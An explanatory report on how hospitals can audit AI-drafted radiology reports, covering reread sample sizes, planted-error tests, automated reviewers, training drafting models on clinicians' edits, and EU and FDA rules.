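A hospital can use viewing time to help decide which unedited reports to examine, as long as it compares each time with how long the same radiologist usually spends on similar images without a draft.

The time a radiologist keeps an image open would become a less useful measure if managers punished short times, because a radiologist can leave an image open while doing something else. It is safer to use short times to choose which reports to reread, and to judge how well the radiologist checked the draft by what the second reading finds.

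If the hospital rereads a larger share of the fast reports than of the others, it has to adjust its estimate of the overall error rate. Suppose radiologists sign 1,000 reports unedited in a month, 200 of them unusually fast. The hospital rereads 100 of the fast reports and finds errors in five (5%), then rereads 50 of the other 800 and finds an error in one (2%). Fast reports make up a fifth of the total, so the estimated overall rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.6%. Pooling the two samples would give six in 150, or 4%, which is too high because two-thirds of the reread reports were fast.

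### Rereading unedited reports

In a blinded second reading, another radiologist interprets the images without seeing the draft or the signed report, because the draft could mislead the second radiologist in the same way as the first. Someone then compares the two interpretations, and a third radiologist settles any important disagreement. In the Mayo Clinic study, this last step removed many false alarms.

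The hospital should mix in some reports that radiologists wrote without an AI draft, because readers disagree about those too. *RADAR* cites discrepancy rates of about 3–5% for routine examinations, and research in which about 2.6% of emergency readings had a discrepancy serious enough to require notifying the treating doctor directly. So finding discrepancies in 3% of unedited AI drafts would not show that radiologists had checked them less carefully than their own work.

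The number of reports to reread depends on how rare the errors are. Suppose 2% of unedited reports contain an important error. Each randomly chosen report then has a 98% chance of containing none, and the chance that *n* reports all contain none is 0.98ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the hospital needs this number to be no more than 0.05:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3

It must therefore reread 149 reports. If the second reader misses some of the errors, it needs more.

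| Unedited reports with an error | Rereads needed if the second reader finds every error | Rereads needed if the second reader finds 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 2% | 149 | 186 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 748 |

A hospital can use an audit of this size to detect a problem, but it will get only a rough estimate of the error rate. If a perfect reader finds no errors in 149 reports, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 2%, which still allows almost 200 faulty reports in every 10,000. If the reader finds one error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 3.7%. Comparing AI drafts with reports written without them requires a much larger sample, about 1,140 reports of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 4%.

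A hospital can estimate the catch rate, the share of draft errors that radiologists correct, without planting errors in the drafts. A second radiologist rereads a sample of edited and unedited reports to find which draft lines were wrong and how many of those the first radiologist corrected. The sample needs edited reports because every error in an unedited report is one the first radiologist missed.

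### Planting errors without harming patients

Planted errors give a faster answer, because the hospital knows where they are and doesn't have to wait for the tool to make them. They can also test a specific weakness. For example, an auditor could remove a correct line about a rib fracture from a draft to see whether radiologists notice omissions.

The safest way to test whether radiologists catch errors in drafts is to use past examinations. The hospital adds an old X-ray with an altered draft to a radiologist's worklist under a test identity, and keeps the report out of any patient's record. This exposes no patient to the error, but the radiologist spends time on an examination that needs no report. The test also works only if it looks like ordinary work.

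Planting an error in a current patient's draft is much harder to justify. The software would have to hold the signed report, show the radiologist the error and release the report only after it was corrected. Even a short delay could matter in an emergency department. If the hold failed, a doctor or patient might read a false result within minutes. Excluding urgent patients and dangerous errors would reduce the risk, but the audit would then measure only how well radiologists catch minor errors in routine work.

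Radiologists should know that the hospital runs such tests, even if they don't know which drafts are involved. Knowing this may make them more careful, which would be good for patients but could make the catch rate in the audit higher than usual.

Small audits are also too imprecise to rank individuals. A radiologist who catches 24 of 30 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 80%, but the true rate could reasonably be anywhere between 61% and 92%.

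### Automated reviewers

Software can check far more reports than people can. *RADAR* tests whether a model that can read images can also assess a proposed edit. The model receives CT images, a trainee's preliminary report and a suggested change, but not the senior radiologist's final report. It has to determine whether the images support the change, rate how serious the underlying problem is, and classify the edit as a correction, an addition or a clarification.

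Radiologists' real edits were nearly all sound, so the researchers added plausible but incorrect ones to test whether the models would reject them. The best model correctly judged whether the images supported the edit for 69% of the resulting 274 test edits. No model got all three answers right more than 34% of the time. Giving the models more of each CT scan did not reliably help.

A single accuracy figure can be misleading, as the results for real edits alone show. The best model correctly judged whether the images supported the edit for 80% of the 153 real edits. A program that approved every edit without looking at an image would have scored 86%, because the radiologist who set the correct answers fully agreed with 132 of them.

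These results cover trainees' reports from one hospital, and newer models may do better. The task also addresses only part of oversight, because the model needs a suggested edit to judge. For an unedited report, a person or another program would first have to suggest what might be wrong.

Language-model proofreaders check the report's text for errors. RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* describes work by Yifan Peng and colleagues on four kinds of error in chest X-ray reports: reversed negation, confusion of left and right, wrong descriptions of change over time, and transcription mistakes. The team trained and tested models on reports with errors that GPT-4 had inserted. They scored each model by F1, which combines how many errors it finds with how often its warnings are right. A perfect score is 1. Further training on such reports raised the score of the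 open model Llama 3 from 0.538 to 0.780, compared with 0.683 for GPT-4.

The team then ran the retrained Llama model and GPT-4 on 55,339 real reports. Both models flagged the same type of error in 606 of them, about 1%. Two radiologists checked 200 of the flagged reports. Both confirmed the error in 99, and at least one did in 163. A hospital using this system would therefore have had to review only about 1 report in 100, and about half to four-fifths of the warnings would have been worth acting on. The check did not measure how many errors the models missed in the reports they did not flag.

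A proofreader that checks only the text can catch a fracture listed on the left in the findings and on the right in the impression. It can't detect a fracture that is on the image but missing from both sections, or one that is in the draft but not on the image. This is a serious limitation with AI drafts, which can be internally consistent but wrong about the image.

### Training a model on its editors' corrections

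Developers can also use edits to train the next version of a drafting tool. The simplest method is to train the model to produce the signed text instead of its original draft. Jeong and colleagues found that this can make a model invent more, because clinicians often add facts the model never received. For example, a radiologist might write that a nodule has not changed since a scan at another hospital. A model trained on that sentence without the other scan may learn to write such comparisons even when it has no earlier scan to compare.

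Real edits to AI-drafted hospital records are not publicly available, so Jeong and colleagues simulated them. They had three small language models draft summaries of 5,821 hospital stays. GPT-5.5 then revised each draft to match the content and style of the clinician's original summary. The team based the types of edits on real changes to visit notes. Experts checked 25 of the simulated edits and judged them all reasonable.

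Training on the raw edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patients' records. For Qwen 2.5, a score for matching medical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while an accuracy score on a five-point scale fell from 3.39 to 1.94. When Jeong and colleagues first removed edits that the earlier notes did not support, the models kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Experts who compared summaries for ten hospital stays found that the original model's summary was better supported by the record than that of the model trained on raw edits in eight cases. The summary from the model trained on filtered edits was at least as well supported as the original model's in nine cases.

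The filter can itself introduce errors, because it replaces unsupported edits with the draft's wording. Suppose a radiologist deletes "pneumonia" after the referring doctor explains by phone that the shadow is a bruise from a fall. The filter could restore "pneumonia", and the model would then train on the wrong diagnosis. Leaving the disputed line out of the training text would avoid this. Filtering would also be harder in radiology, because the software would have to judge whether the image supports an edit, a task that was difficult for models in *RADAR*.

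Uncorrected errors are a separate danger. The model trains on the signed text as if it were correct, so any error left in it becomes a training example. Jeong and colleagues did not test this, and their simulation could hardly have shown it, because GPT-5.5 revised every draft to match a complete clinician-written summary.

Suppose a model makes unsupported claims in 5% of its lines and wrongly expands abbreviations in another 5%. If reviewers catch 82% of the unsupported claims and 27% of the wrong expansions, as in the children's emergency department trial, the signed text would contain unsupported claims in 0.9% of lines and wrong expansions in about 3.7%. A model that learned to reproduce this text would make fewer errors overall, but wrong expansions would rise from half of the errors to about 80%. Reviewers would edit its drafts far less often, and much of the remaining risk would lie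 in errors they seldom catch.

A developer can limit this by testing each new version on images that independent radiologists have read and the model has never trained on. Reports from blinded second readings are also better training material than other unedited reports, because someone has checked the unchanged lines.

### What the rules require of the reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. The article does not set a minimum viewing time or a minimum share of errors that must be caught, so a hospital would still have to decide what counts as adequate checking.

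These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws regulate. *EU AI Omnibus*, a summary of the political agreement behind the change, puts medical devices in the later group. A drafting tool that counts as a high-risk medical device would therefore have until August 2028. But hospitals that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, as Data Protection Report (2026) explains.

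In the United States, companies need FDA authorisation to sell tools that draft reports from images. In June, Palmer (2026) wrote in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* that the agency had not authorised any of the tools then in development. Radiology practices were already using some of them in approved research studies. The tools included Cognita's chest X-ray model, which received a breakthrough designation in March, and Aidoc's First Read, whose designation covers only detecting and describing four life-threatening findings.

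In late November, Harrison.ai's drafting tool was still for investigational use only. The company also said in its statement that just 16% of devices with a breakthrough designation have received FDA authorisation.

The FDA's August discussion paper sets no requirements. One of its main questions is whether the agency should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That monitoring could include independent clinicians reviewing a sample of real outputs, much like the rereading audit described above. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could be months or years away, and the discussion paper leaves open which AI functions count as medical devices.

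In 2024, radiology societies from the United States, Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint statement on AI tools, which suggests ways to monitor the tools' stability and safety in clinical use.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

One objection to more checking is that it uses up the time hospitals buy drafting tools to save. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, complains that doctors have to make sure the AI got it right. Palmer reports that many earlier detection tools failed because they raised too many alerts that radiologists had to double-check.

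In the Northwestern study, drafts saved an average of 18.5 seconds per report on a task that otherwise took about 189. If a second reading takes as long as writing a report without a draft, rereading about one report in ten would cancel the whole saving. A hospital that wants to save time therefore can't reread every report.

Rereading a sample takes much less time. Rereading 149 reports would take just under eight hours, about an eighth of the roughly 61 hours that the drafts saved over the 11,980 reports in the study. Settling disagreements would take additional time. A tool that saved more time would leave more time for checking. Harrison.ai says that its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot reader study, although savings in live work may be smaller.

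However, sampling does little for individual patients. An audit may find that 2% of unedited reports contain an important error, but it corrects only the errors in the reports it samples. Catching the others requires better checking before radiologists sign, which takes time on every report. *VERIFY* (Nawab, 2026) proposes a six-item check for doctors to do as they sign an AI-drafted visit note. If a similar check added 20 seconds to each radiology report, it would take more time than AI drafting saved on average at Northwestern.

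A hospital could reserve the extra time for the kinds of reports in which its audits find the most errors left after editing. If radiologists also signed those reports fastest, some of the time saved came from skipping checks that patients needed, and the hospital should be willing to let radiologists spend that time on those checks.
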